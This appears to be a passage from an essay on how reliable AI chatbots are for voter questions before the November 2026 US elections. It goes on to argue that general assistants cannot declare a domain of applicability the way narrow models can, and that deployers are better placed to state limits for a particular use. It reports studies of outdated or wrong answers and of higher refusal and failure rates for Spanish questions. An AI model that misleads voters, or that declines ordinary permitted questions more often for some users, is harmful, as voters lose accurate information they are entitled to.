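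The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test before the November 2026 elections. Its researchers put common voter questions, taken from Google's search suggestions, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. These included the 5.9% of the sample that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day.

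Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. Gardner reports outdated or false information in about a third of Claude's answers about voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Gardner reports that the chatbots also failed to answer voting questions much more often in Spanish, with refusals, errors or blanks making up 32% of responses, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. These figures combine deliberate refusals with technical failures, so they can't show whether the chatbots were being reasonably cautious by declining mainly where they would otherwise have been wrong.

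A list of links in place of an AI summary is roughly equivalent to a blank area on a map. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began replacing some written summaries with such lists from about 2 February 2026, apparently more often for election questions. When researchers asked the AI why, its answer listed accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making AI search more profitable. This answer is weak evidence of Google's motives, since it may itself be a hallucination. A list of links makes no false claim, but the voter has to find the right page. States United criticises the new format for not consistently recommending official state sources.

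A more useful declaration would specify what an answer covers. An assistant for Ohio voters could display a notice that it answers questions about registration and polling places for the election of 3 November 2026, using the state's official pages as they stood on 20 October. A user in Michigan would know not to rely on it, and someone reading an answer on 1 November would know to check for changes. The operator could also test the assistant thoroughly, because the number of likely questions is manageable.

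### Why a general-purpose assistant has no declared domain

No developer could write such a statement for every use of ChatGPT. A toxicity model predicts one defined property, and its developer can list the chemicals used to build it. A general assistant accepts any text, and people can ask the same question for different purposes. Someone may ask about the effects of a pesticide to write a school essay, to write a crime novel or to decide how to treat a sick dog. In Parker's terms, the user, the method and the circumstances all change while the model stays the same, so evidence that the model is adequate for the essay is not evidence that it is adequate for treating the dog.

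Regulators' usual check on a secret model would also be hard to carry out on a chatbot. In its 2004 notes, the OECD warned that nobody can independently establish a model's performance without information about its algorithm. Under the more flexible 2023 framework, an assessor may accept a commercial model whose workings are partly secret if running the same version on the same input reproduces the prediction. Chatbots do not meet this condition because they pick words partly at random, search results change, and developers replace old versions. To run the check, an assessor would need a saved copy of the model, its settings and the documents it used.

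Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid narrow limits. Those who declare a toxicity model's domain gain access to a regulated market, but those who sell a chatbot as a help with everything would lose customers by listing what it can't do. The labelling proposal also says that vendors may prefer to keep some limits private.

A developer can publish the limits that apply to every use of a model, such as its knowledge cutoff and the languages tested, along with error and abstention rates for broad subjects. Whoever deploys the model for a particular use has to state the limits specific to that use. A clinic, for example, knows who will read the answers, which documents it has supplied and what happens if a dose is wrong.
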